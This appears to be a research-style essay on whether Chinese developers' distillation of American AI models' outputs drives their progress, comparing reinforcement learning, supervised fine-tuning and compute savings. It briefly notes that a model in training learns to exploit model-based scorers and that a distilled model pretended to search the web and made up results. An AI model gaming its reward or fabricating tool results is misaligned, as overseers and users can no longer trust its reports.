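Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training therefore reinforces the model's own habits that lead to right answers. The update also uses the ratio between the probability the model now gives each token and the probability it gave that token when it wrote the attempt. For a text that Claude wrote, the update would need the probability Claude gave each token, which a competitor can't get from the API.

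Millidge argues that the real leaps in capability come from RL, which can amplify a weak signal in surprisingly few steps. In his view, developers mostly struggle to build varied training environments that a model can't cheat, scoring programs that rarely make mistakes, and infrastructure that copes with attempts written by a slightly outdated copy of the model. He says they have to build all of this themselves. Lambert adds that distillation mattered more before developers scaled up RL, because SFT then accounted for a larger share of the improvement over the pretrained model. He expects distillation's effect to keep shrinking.

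### R1-Zero: reasoning without borrowed traces

The sceptics' best experimental evidence comes from DeepSeek itself. Before R1, the company trained R1-Zero from the pretrained version of V3 using RL alone, without SFT (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The model received problems in mathematics, coding and logic, with an instruction to write its reasoning before its answer. A program rewarded correct answers and the required layout. DeepSeek did not use another model as the scorer because it had found that a model in training learns to exploit such scorers.

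Training took 10,400 steps. At each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. Its score on the 2024 AIME exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, compared with 74% for OpenAI's o1. When DeepSeek took the most common answer from 16 attempts, the model scored 86.7%. Its reasoning grew much longer during training, and the model began to stop and recheck its work, often with the word "wait", although nobody had given it examples of this.

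R1-Zero also had serious defects. It mixed English and Chinese in the same line of reasoning, and its text was hard to read. It was poor at following instructions and at general requests. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in several stages, beginning with SFT on thousands of readable examples and continuing with RL, more SFT and more RL. It tested the model along the way:

| Test (score, %) | R1-Zero: RL only | R1 after the first examples, before RL | Finished R1 |
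|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 87.6 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 53.3 |

On mathematics and science, R1-Zero did about as well as the finished R1 or better. This supports Millidge, who concedes that training without examples was less efficient and the result "slightly wonky". But the same table supports the accusers. Training on thousands of examples, without RL, raised the model's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%. That is about 70% of the gain that took R1-Zero 5.3 million attempts, though part of both gains may come from the model learning to lay out an answer. DeepSeek writes that it used reasoning R1-Zero had discovered to train other models. A developer that copied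 such reasoning from a rival could skip much of the trial and error.

R1-Zero was not entirely free of outside influence either. Its pretraining text contained answers by OpenAI's models, as DeepSeek has acknowledged, and a good deal of worked reasoning. DeepSeek says the worked reasoning enabled the model to produce plausible solutions, from which RL could pick the best. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an independent study, notes that the sources of the RL training data are unknown. The experiment therefore shows that a developer does not need to collect a rival's traces deliberately, but not that reasoning can emerge in a model that has never seen any.

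Mahmood cited a 2025 finding by the House committee on China that it was "highly likely" DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation from OpenAI's models to create R1. Even if the finding is correct, it does little to weaken the R1-Zero result, because R1-Zero had no supervised fine-tuning stage in which to learn from OpenAI's outputs.

The kind of task is a more important limit. RL worked for R1-Zero because a program could check the answers. DeepSeek calls pure RL an open challenge for tasks such as writing, where no reliable scorer exists. DeepSeek had also done little RL on software engineering because testing each attempt took so long, and R1 was not much better at it than V3. Anthropic says the later campaigns mainly targeted software engineering and long tasks.

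A newer model partly fills this gap. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) says that the company built a reasoning model without distilling from other developers. The technical report (Microsoft AI, 2026) gives scores of 97.0% on the 2025 AIME and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, and Microsoft describes the model as among the strongest of its size. Millidge cites it as further support, although he doubts that Microsoft removed every reasoning trace from its training text, because the internet is now full of them. Microsoft's success also shows only that one of the world's richest companies can do without a rival's outputs, not that a smaller company with fewer chips could do so as quickly.

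### The strongest model is often not the best teacher

If extraction were the main source of progress, access to the best American model should matter a great deal, but experiments on choosing a teacher model suggest a more complicated picture. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on building an SFT dataset for reasoning. In one set, they had different teachers answer the same kinds of questions, trained a copy of the same small Qwen model on 31,600 answers from each, and tested the students.

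QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, even though R1 was larger and stronger, leading by 23 percentage points on one science test. When the teachers answered mathematics questions, QwQ's student averaged 71.6 on mathematics tests and R1's student 64.8. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus was a far worse teacher. The student trained on its answers to coding questions scored 0.5 on coding tests, compared with 29.5 for QwQ's student. One possible reason for QwQ's success is that it belongs to the same Qwen family as the student, so its text may have been closer to what the student would have written itself.

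Lambert reports that the OpenThoughts and Olmo teams have found it very hard to update their methods to use the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works best. He concludes that the most advanced models may not be the ones that make distillation useful. Developers could use open-weight models instead, and may find them easier to learn from because they can modify them. An accuser could answer that a Chinese open-weight model trained on Claude's text passes on some of Claude's abilities, so developers who learn from it still benefit from the original extraction.

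Sceptics less often mention how well the final OpenThoughts model did. Trained by SFT alone on 1.2 million examples, it averaged 55.3 on twelve tests, while models of about the same size that other groups had trained with RL averaged between 51.6 and 53.2. For small models in mid-2025, copying a good teacher was at least as effective as RL. Guha and colleagues did not study data for RL, so their work cannot show how much of a teacher's advantage or disadvantage remains after a long RL run.

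### Teachers that a developer builds itself

In 2026, several developers adopted a form of distillation that depends much less on rivals. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei et al., 2026) describes how it works at Xiaomi, one of the companies Anthropic accuses. The developer first gives a model general SFT, then trains several copies of it with RL, each in one field, such as mathematics or software engineering. These specialists become the teachers of a final student, which starts from the same SFT model.

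The student writes its own attempt at a task, and the matching specialist reads it and gives a probability for every token. With $q$ for the teacher's probability and $p$ for the student's, as before, token $y_j$ in the attempt gets the advantage

$$A_j = \log q(y_j \mid x, y_{<j}) - \log p(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −2.3, and training makes that token less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.9, the advantage is 0.59. The student gets a correction at every token, rather than one score for a whole attempt as in ordinary RL. It also learns how to continue from its own mistakes, which it would rarely see in a teacher's text.

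On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the student gained 94% of the improvement that the specialists had made in their own fields. SFT on text written by the same specialists achieved 82% overall and only 65% in software engineering. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3, Zhipu's GLM-5 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash among the models whose developers have adopted the method.

Claude can't easily fill the teacher's role here, because the teacher has to supply probabilities for text that the student wrote, which an API does not normally return. An outside teacher may also make the student worse. Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with a much larger and stronger Qwen model. The student scored 54.5% on the 2026 AIME before this stage, 65.3% after training with the specialist, and 51.6% after training with the stronger teacher. In a variant that compared the 64 most probable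 tokens at each position, training collapsed and the score dropped below 1%. The stronger model's probabilities differed too much from the student's, so training mostly penalised the student's choices without steering it towards better ones.

Rivals' outputs can still enter at the start of training, through the SFT data. The specialists and the final student all start from the same SFT model, so they inherit whatever it learned from those outputs. Some of Ma and colleagues' own SFT data came from other developers' models, including an open-weight model from OpenAI.

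### What developers could use instead

Xu and Millidge argue that a Chinese developer cut off from American models would soon adjust. Xu regards extraction as a shortcut for companies that lack good data. China has no equivalent of Scale, Surge or Mercor, the American firms that pay experts to write and check training material. One Chinese team told his group that it had tried local suppliers but found their quality too poor. Xu thinks such an industry is easy to enter and would grow if developers needed it, so a cut-off would be only a temporary setback. Millidge points out that China has plenty of experts who could write solutions, and suspects that developers prefer to distil because it is much cheaper.

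Xu even suggested that leaving the supply open might help American companies. He argued, according to Lambert in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, that developers who rely on this "crutch" may never learn the techniques they need to take the lead. This assumes that they copy instead of building their own methods, but Chinese developers' research on RL suggests that they do both.

Later accusations have also weakened part of Xu's explanation. In mid-2026 he wrote that developers inside large technology companies need extraction much less, because they can use data from the rest of the business. He allowed that they might do it anyway, but noted that Anthropic had not caught any. Anthropic has since accused both Xiaomi and Alibaba. If Alibaba, one of China's largest internet companies, was the heaviest user of extraction, a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation.

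### How extraction also serves reinforcement learning

The accusers' main answer is that developers also used Claude to grade answers, write tasks and develop training environments. Anthropic adds that Xiaomi had Claude reconstruct programmers' working environments from records of their coding sessions, and used the results for RL as well as SFT. Millidge says developers must build these things, among others, for themselves. If Anthropic is right, they still built them, but used a rival's model for part of the work.

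Lambert replied in August that the numbers were very small. He also thinks the strongest models are too expensive to use as teachers throughout RL and would not help much, because grading during RL is messy. The size of R1-Zero's training run supports his view up to a point. Even if all 150,000 exchanges in Anthropic's February figure for DeepSeek were for grading, they would have covered fewer than 3% of R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts.

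However, a developer needs only a limited number of judgements from a rival, because it can use them to train its own reward model to grade the remaining attempts. DeepSeek trained a reward model for R1's general helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers, so 150,000 exchanges could be enough for a similar one. But DeepSeek used its own model, V3, to judge those pairs. Using Claude instead helps only if its judgements are better, and no accuser has published a measurement of that.

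Lambert's point about small numbers has also weakened. A month after he made it, Anthropic published a count of exchanges for DeepSeek that was about 80 times the February one, though it did not say how many were used for RL.

### The value of the first examples

A good start also reduces the compute RL needs. GRPO compares a model's attempts at a question with one another, so the model learns nothing if all 16 fail equally. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries has only a 1.6% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. If some good examples raise its success rate to one in 20, that chance rises to 56%, and the same number of attempts produces a useful signal 35 times as often.

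Millidge accepts that RL needs some initial success but says getting it is rarely the bottleneck. A developer can sample many attempts, keep the best and fine-tune the model on those, which he calls "a bit inefficient". That description is fair for a model that already succeeds fairly often, as R1-Zero did on the AIME from the start. But a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts must generate about 999 failures for each example. DeepSeek found that training small models on R1's reasoning worked better than giving them the same RL directly, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025).

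The sceptics' argument is weakest when a developer enters a new field. Lambert himself conceded in February that a developer without an established training process for some skill could get "massive performance boosts" from quickly distilling the leading model. In August he gave the example of CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American developers are far ahead. A few answers from a frontier model could supply the first SFT dataset for that field. This situation recurs because leading developers keep extending their models to new fields. A competitor that can copy the first examples each time gets a new head start, even if it has to do all the later RL itself.

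Lambert's May article describes another way a small extraction can have a large effect. A developer might use a GPT model to write training data for a small program that converts documents into clean text, run that program on a huge collection, and train a new model on the result. Lambert uses the example to show how hard it is to say whether the new model is "distilled" from GPT. For the same reason, sceptics can't assume that GPT contributed little just because few of its own words reach the new model.

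The accusers' case is weakest on whether the gains from distillation last to the end of training. Anthropic says its research found significant gains, but those measured straight after SFT may mostly disappear once the models being compared go through RL. DeepSeek's first examples raised its model's AIME score by 43 points before any RL, yet the finished R1 beat R1-Zero by only 1.9 points. Anthropic could test this by training two copies of an open-weight model, one with Claude's reasoning traces and one without, and comparing them after the same amount of RL.

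## The defence: an ordinary practice of companies and researchers everywhere

Defenders of distillation do not dispute that Chinese developers learn from American models. They point out that American researchers have openly trained on companies' models since 2023, that American companies do it too, and that the accusers built their own models from other people's writing without asking. These arguments defend the practice in general. Moonshot instead denied in July 2026 that it had used distillation to build Kimi K3, crediting its own innovations, according to Military Times' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026).

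### Three university projects

University researchers trained on companies' outputs because they wanted to study models that follow instructions, and the best ones belonged to companies that kept the weights to themselves. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) described a cheap substitute built at Stanford. The researchers started with 175 pairs of instructions and answers written by people, and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 write more in the same style until they had 52,000, which cost less than $500. Fine-tuning a small version of Meta's LLaMA model on these examples took three hours on eight chips and cost less than $100.

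The five students on the team then compared answers from Alpaca and its teacher without knowing which was which. They preferred Alpaca's 90 times and the teacher's 89 times. This is limited evidence that Alpaca matched its teacher, because the requests were everyday ones, such as writing an email, and the judges had built Alpaca. Alpaca had picked up the teacher's style, including its short answers, but it wrongly named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania.

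The team prohibited commercial use, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade using its model to develop competitors. It still published the 52,000 examples, judging that the benefit to research outweighed the risk, and thanked OpenAI for "paving the path". It did not warn about depending on a teacher model.

Two of Alpaca's senior researchers, Percy Liang and Tatsunori Hashimoto, later joined a project that needed far fewer examples. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) put 59,029 questions to one of Google's Gemini models and stored its reasoning traces and answers. They threw out badly formatted questions and most of those that a Qwen model could already solve, then picked 1,000 from 50 subject areas, favouring long traces. Only 53.6% of the chosen answers were correct, which the team accepted because it cared more about the reasoning than the answers.

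Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 chips, or about seven chip-hours. The model's score on the 2024 AIME exam rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. It reached 56.7% when the researchers made the model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Gemini scored 60.0%, one more correct answer on the 30-question exam. Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 chip-hours and brought no clear improvement.

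Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the Qwen model could already reason, because it had seen so much reasoning in pretraining, and that the 1,000 examples merely activated the ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which covers the same experiment, treats this as established. This explanation would help the defenders, because it would mean the student's own developer had given it most of its reasoning ability before the teacher contributed anything. But the researchers inferred it from the small number of examples and did not test it directly. An accuser could also reply that the activating step is the part Google had paid to develop.

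*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) records that the team replaced Gemini's traces with traces from DeepSeek-R1 for the next version, s1.1. American academics were now training their model on a Chinese model's output, which DeepSeek's licence for R1 allows.

About ten weeks after OpenAI announced its o1 models, Huang, Zou and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained a Qwen mathematics model on the o1 models' answers (*O1 Replication Journey*, 2024). According to *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), the team had o1-mini, a smaller model in the series, expand its summaries of the hidden reasoning into full traces. After training on tens of thousands of examples, the Qwen model solved 13 of the 30 AIME problems. The researchers presented this as surpassing o1-preview, an early version of o1, which solved 12, but o1-mini, which probably produced the training answers, solved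 21.

The team also selected about 5,000 of the answers, translated them into Chinese and trained a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-72B, on 10,750 examples in the two languages. Although the examples were all mathematical, experts' ratings of the model's answers to general planning requests rose from 81.6 to 88.0 on one set and from 77.2 to 87.2 on another. Its accuracy on one set of Chinese factual questions fell from 69.1% to 62.7%, which the researchers blamed on longer reasoning, in which the model pretended to search the web and made up the results. They didn't give the cost, but recommended distillation as a cost-effective way to get long reasoning traces.

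Of the three teams, only Huang and colleagues also warned about dependence. They wrote that a student model can never truly surpass its teacher, that easy gains draw effort away from basic methods, and that young researchers who only distil will not learn to solve problems from first principles. They still called distillation a valuable tool. This limit on the student is probably less firm than they thought, because a developer can continue training it with reinforcement learning (RL) after distilling.

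They also complained that developers often distilled without disclosing it, and they scored seven attempts to reproduce o1 for transparency. Moonshot's k0-math got 16 points out of 100, an early version of DeepSeek's R1 got 20, and their own work got 79. A low score shows that a developer had published little, not that it had distilled. In a footnote, the team cited OpenAI's terms, described its own distillation as strictly for research and declined to disclose all of it.

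### From laboratories into Chinese industry

In November 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents to trace how the practice had spread. The article, published by NDTV as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, describes researchers who had American models answer questions, write code and solve hard problems. Companies then developed software to automate the process, and specialist workers prepared material for training smaller Chinese models. A former Alibaba engineer said the practice appeals to developers who are short of computing power because an American model answers a difficult question once, at some expense, and the Chinese team can keep the answer and train a local model on it.

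Companies wrote or co-wrote some of these papers. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the material before training smaller Qwen models on it. In February 2026, researchers from the food-delivery company Meituan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University described using GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems. They used the plans to help train a smaller model to coordinate the agents itself.

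The papers support the defence, because people seldom publish what they consider misconduct. But publishing a practice openly does not mean it was permitted. Alibaba competes with OpenAI, whose terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions. The review also reveals little about covert collection, because papers and patents contain only what companies and researchers chose to disclose.

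Reuters's sources also disagreed about how much the practice contributes to Chinese models' progress. A US official said the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### American companies that learn from others

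Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. The company trained Inkling from scratch but used data from open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the final phase, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher who writes about model design, says the company used this data for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) at the start of that phase. Most of the remaining compute went into RL, for which the company collected more than 30 million of the model's own attempts. This matches the sceptics' view that borrowed text gives a model a start but doesn't replace RL.

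Inkling was not a case of unauthorised distillation, because Moonshot publishes K2.5's weights for others to run. But it complicates the accusers' account, because if some of the answers Moonshot allegedly extracted from Claude were used to train K2.5, an American start-up has learned from Claude indirectly without breaking any agreement with Anthropic.

Cursor, an American company that makes a coding tool, borrowed more directly by building its Composer 2 model on the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It did not name Kimi at the launch in March 2026, which its co-founder Aman Sanger later called "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Moonshot welcomed the model in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, and described Cursor's access as part of an authorised commercial partnership. The case shows that American companies also build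 on Chinese work and don't always say so at first, although building on another model's weights is not distillation.

The closest American parallel to the Chinese campaigns is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Musk testified in a federal court in California on 30 April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyer asked whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, and Musk replied that AI companies generally did this. When the lawyer asked if that was a yes, he answered "Partly", according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI’s Models*. He later said it was standard practice to use other AIs to validate one's own, according to a Reuters report cited by TechRound. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) called the admission perhaps the biggest revelation of the trial so far, but TechCrunch's *Elon Musk testifies that xAI trained Grok on OpenAI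 models* notes that tech workers had widely assumed American developers distilled one another's models.

Musk's answer carries some weight because he gave it under oath and it reflected badly on his company. But "partly" leaves the number of exchanges, the period and the method unclear, and checking a model against another is different from training on the other's answers. Musk also had a reason to describe the practice as universal. Even so, xAI competes directly with OpenAI, whose terms restrict this use. xAI's model, Grok, is on the US agencies' list of models that Chinese companies extracted from, so xAI appears to have both used the practice and been subject to it.

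Not every American case involves a competitor acting against the owner's wishes. Huang and colleagues cite Phi-1, a 2023 coding model trained on text generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, developed it.

### The charge of hypocrisy

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic trained their models on huge numbers of web pages and books, mostly without asking the people who wrote them. Anthropic also downloaded millions of books from pirate sites, as a federal judge found in 2025. Critics ask why taking a model's answers should be theft when the companies did not consider it theft to take the writing they trained the model on.

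In some respects the accusers' own conduct looks worse. Most writers received nothing when developers copied their work, whereas a distiller often pays for the answers it collects. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, which suggests that it paid for at least some of its use. Many websites' terms also forbid automated copying, and a developer that ignored them is badly placed to insist on its own terms. Authors also complain, much as Anthropic does, that the copier now competes with them.

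The accusers can answer in part that someone who publishes a web page offers it to every reader, while a customer who opens an account with Anthropic first agrees to conditions. This distinction is reasonable for the open web, but it does not cover pirated books. The accusers can also argue that a language model does not replace any particular novel, while a student model trained on Claude's coding answers competes for Claude's customers. This argument is weaker for news articles and reference works, which a chatbot's answer can replace. American courts have not yet settled whether training on such material without permission is lawful.

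Even if the charge is fair, it does not make extraction acceptable. If copying without consent is wrong, then Anthropic wronged authors, and Alibaba wronged Anthropic and also benefited indirectly from the authors' work. If it is not wrong, each company may train on whatever it can lawfully obtain, but the fake accounts still need a separate justification. The charge is a stronger objection to the idea that a model's answers belong to the company that runs it, because it is hard to defend that idea while denying authors a similar claim over their books.

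Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai see a political purpose behind the outrage. They write that a US Senate hearing called "Stealth Stealing" applied an older story about Chinese theft of American intellectual property to distillation, and they expect export controls and sanctions to target models and algorithms more directly. Fudan is a Chinese state university, so it is not a neutral observer. Even so, the word "theft" prejudges a dispute that is largely about a company's terms of service.

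### Whether scale and deception make a moral difference

Few accusers condemn distillation itself. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think-tank, calls abuse of the method "adversarial distillation". It objects that the practice violates Western companies' terms, gives Chinese developers a shortcut to the frontier, and produces models that end up in military and public-security systems.

None of these reasons depends on deception. If xAI trained on OpenAI's answers against OpenAI's terms, the first reason applies to xAI too. The second would apply to any company that learns from a stronger competitor, though Jamestown objects to it only in China's case. The third concerns how the finished model is used, and would be just as serious if the developer had bought every answer openly. Comparing the covert campaigns with the other cases helps show what is unusual about them.

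| Case | Did the developer name the teacher? | Does it compete with the teacher's owner? | False accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, s1 and the Shanghai Jiao Tong work | yes | no | none alleged |
| Alibaba's 2025 paper, with GPT-4 and GPT-4o | yes | yes | none alleged |
| Thinking Machines, with Kimi K2.5 | yes | yes | not needed, because the weights are public |
| xAI, with OpenAI's models | when questioned in court | yes | none alleged |
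| Alibaba, with Claude in 2026 | no | yes | almost 25,000, according to Anthropic's June letter |
| Moonshot, with Claude in 2026 | no | yes | 5,380 in one ten-day operation, according to Anthropic |

Scale separates these cases less clearly than the accusers suggest. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are about 2,600 times the number of questions that the s1 team put to Gemini. But the s1 team's 59,029 questions equal more than a third of the 150,000 exchanges in Anthropic's first accusation against DeepSeek, and nobody called s1 an attack. The main difference was that the s1 team did not sell a rival to Gemini. Scale alone does not make an innocent act wrong, though it makes a wrong act worse. A large number of exchanges is good evidence of a serious commercial purpose, and it probably increases the loss to the teacher model's owner.

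Deception is a better dividing line, although the bans on Chinese customers explain part of the deception. Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, so a developer there has no straightforward way to buy Claude's answers under its own name, while an American competitor can open an account. Two companies may therefore break the same rule about training, one with thousands of fake accounts and the other with none. So the fake accounts do not show that Chinese developers care less about other companies' terms than American ones do.

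The false accounts are still wrong, because a seller may refuse a customer, and a customer who returns under a false name deceives the seller, whatever the purchase is for. Alibaba's accounts would have been just as deceptive if it had never trained on the answers. So "everyone distils" is a good reply to the complaint about training, but it is irrelevant to the complaint about fraud.

Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding customers' requests to Claude. This is the conduct hardest to call ordinary, and the university projects and American cases include nothing like it. If the accusation is true, the forwarding exposed the data of people who had no part in the dispute.

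Some Chinese developers also seem unsure what the defence covers. According to NDTV, they have asked China's industry regulator in recent months where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection of outputs for training begins. Reuters attributed this to one person, who linked the question to growing political sensitivity. The question is therefore not an admission of guilt, but developers would have had less reason to ask it if they were confident that all of this was standard practice.

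## How much time, computing power and money extraction saves

Debates about how much a developer gains from distillation mix up four quantities: the calendar time needed to match a capability, the computing power used for training, the money spent, and the quality of the finished model. A gain in one need not bring an equal gain in another. A developer might copy a leading model's skill at mathematics within weeks, for little money, and still have a model that is far worse at most other work.

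The evidence is strongest for training compute, where a several-fold saving looks plausible. The most detailed estimate of the time saved is about half a year, but it depends on an assumed link between compute and progress. There is less evidence on money, and most of the public argument about it concerns a single misunderstood figure.

### From copied style to copied reasoning

In the first careful study of imitation, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on between 300,000 and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on automatic tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered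 heavily. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, orderly style, and raters who didn't check the facts mistook it for ability. The same mistake may explain the near-tie between Stanford's Alpaca and its teacher.

The Berkeley team got better results from narrow imitation. When they trained the student on questions and answers made to resemble one test of factual knowledge, it came much closer to ChatGPT on that test. They concluded that open developers would gain more from better pretrained models than from more imitation.

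Since then, pretrained models have become much stronger, and many are free to download. Teachers now also write out their reasoning, so a student can copy a method as well as a manner. DeepSeek showed the effect in January 2025, when it fine-tuned several open-weight models on 800,000 examples, about 600,000 of them reasoning and the rest general material. It used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone, with no reinforcement learning (RL). Epoch AI set out the scores of the students built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5:

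| Model | Active parameters | Pretraining compute (R1 = 1) | AIME 2024, % | MATH, % | GPQA Diamond, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | about 1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | about 0.5 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | about 0.25 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | about 0.05 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

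Active parameters are those a model uses for each token. The compute column is a rough estimate, calculated by multiplying active parameters by the number of pretraining tokens the developers reported. They reported about 18 trillion for Qwen2.5 and 14.8 trillion for V3, the model R1 was built on.

The largest student came close to R1 on MATH and within ten points on the other two tests. But its pretraining had taken about as much compute as R1's, so copying saved compute only in the later reasoning stage. The smaller students saved pretraining compute too, though how much depends on the test. With a quarter of R1's pretraining compute, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 95% as high as R1 on MATH but only about 70% as high on AIME and GPQA. The smallest student scored 33.8% on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would score 25%. The two smallest students also started from versions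 of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had trained specially for mathematics, which explains part of their high MATH scores.

Adding the reasoning took very little compute. Epoch AI estimates that the 800,000 examples had around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion in total. One pass through them took about 1/4,500 of the compute Alibaba had spent pretraining the same model. Even a small student could improve a lot. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, one small DeepSeek model rose from 14.6% to 45.8% on a popular mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples.

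DeepSeek also tried RL on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. After more than 10,000 steps, the model scored 47.0% on AIME and 55.0% on GPQA, while the copy trained on R1's text scored 72.6% and 62.1%. For a model of that size in early 2025, copying a stronger model worked better than learning by trial and error and cost far less. This is the cleanest public comparison of the two methods because both versions started from the same pretrained model.

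The result may not carry over fully to a rival's model, because DeepSeek owned R1 and had its complete reasoning traces, whereas American companies now hide their models' traces. Epoch AI's article describes the student models as trained on R1's full probability distributions, but DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on R1's text, which a competitor could also do. The experiment is therefore closer to extraction than Epoch AI assumed. It doesn't show how a developer would build a model stronger than R1, because R1 first had to learn the reasoning that the students were trained on.

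### How much training compute a developer saves

In an April 2026 article, Epoch AI examines whether developers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI considers three ways to make up for having less compute: inventing better methods, copying other developers' methods, and training on their models' outputs. It doubts that the first two help poorer developers much more than richer ones, because richer developers can also invent and copy. It finds training on other models' outputs the most promising.

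Epoch AI estimated how much pretraining compute the R1 students would need to reach a given score with and without distillation. Distillation cut the requirement severalfold on GPQA and by several orders of magnitude on MATH. The two results differ so much that neither is a good guide to a model's general ability. MATH is also a generous test of distillation, because even the smallest student scored 83.9%, which leaves little room for scores to differ.

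A developer that wants one narrow skill can thus save far more than one that wants a model good at everything. Extraction suits the narrow goal because, as the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) points out, a developer can target specific skills by choosing what to ask the rival's model and how often.

For broad ability, Epoch AI looked for distilled models that kept about 95% of the original's performance across many tests, and found two rough examples. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of their training tokens. Its developers also made other improvements, so distillation accounts for at most a factor of six. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time. But style can sway voters, as the Berkeley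 study found, and the mini models do worse on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge.

Epoch AI infers from this, in what it calls a weak guess, that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it. It would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. The guess seems reasonable, although both cases concern developers who distilled openly or from their own models. A competitor who used fake accounts and saw only summaries of the model's reasoning would presumably gain less.

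The way American companies now use their compute suggests a further limit on savings. Hindustan Times reports that they devote more than half of it to RL and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower that skipped all of this and divided the rest in the same proportions would cut its compute by a little over a factor of two. In practice it can't skip all of it, because the student model must still learn from its own attempts. To cut its compute several-fold, the follower must also build a smaller model or run fewer failed experiments.

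Busbridge and colleagues at Apple studied the question more systematically in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025). They trained students and teachers of between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted an equation that predicts the student's loss (its error at predicting the next token):

$$L_S = f(N_S, D_S, L_T)$$

Here $N_S$ is the number of parameters in the student, $D_S$ is the number of tokens it trains on, and $L_T$ is the teacher's loss. The teacher's size affects the student only through that loss.

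The team found that a developer that has to train a teacher for a single student usually does better to spend all the compute on training the student directly. If the teacher already exists, distillation is more efficient, but only up to a certain amount of compute, which grows with the size of the student. Beyond that point, ordinary training works as well. The team also found that making the teacher stronger can eventually make the student worse.

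A developer that extracts from Claude is in the favourable position, because Anthropic has already paid to train the teacher. The second result suggests that extraction helps developers most when they are short of compute, and helps less as their own budgets grow. Both conclusions are tentative, because Busbridge and colleagues matched the teacher's full probabilities during pretraining, which an API does not allow, and measured next-token prediction rather than skill at long tasks after RL.

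### What the number of tokens can and cannot show

Accusers often cite the volume of extraction as a sign of its value. Interconnects estimates that each exchange contains 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, so the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure would total 160 to 400 billion tokens. That is 8 to 20 times the size of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set, and 40 to 100 times the 4 billion tokens that DeepSeek needed to distil R1. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax alone may have collected 100 billion tokens.

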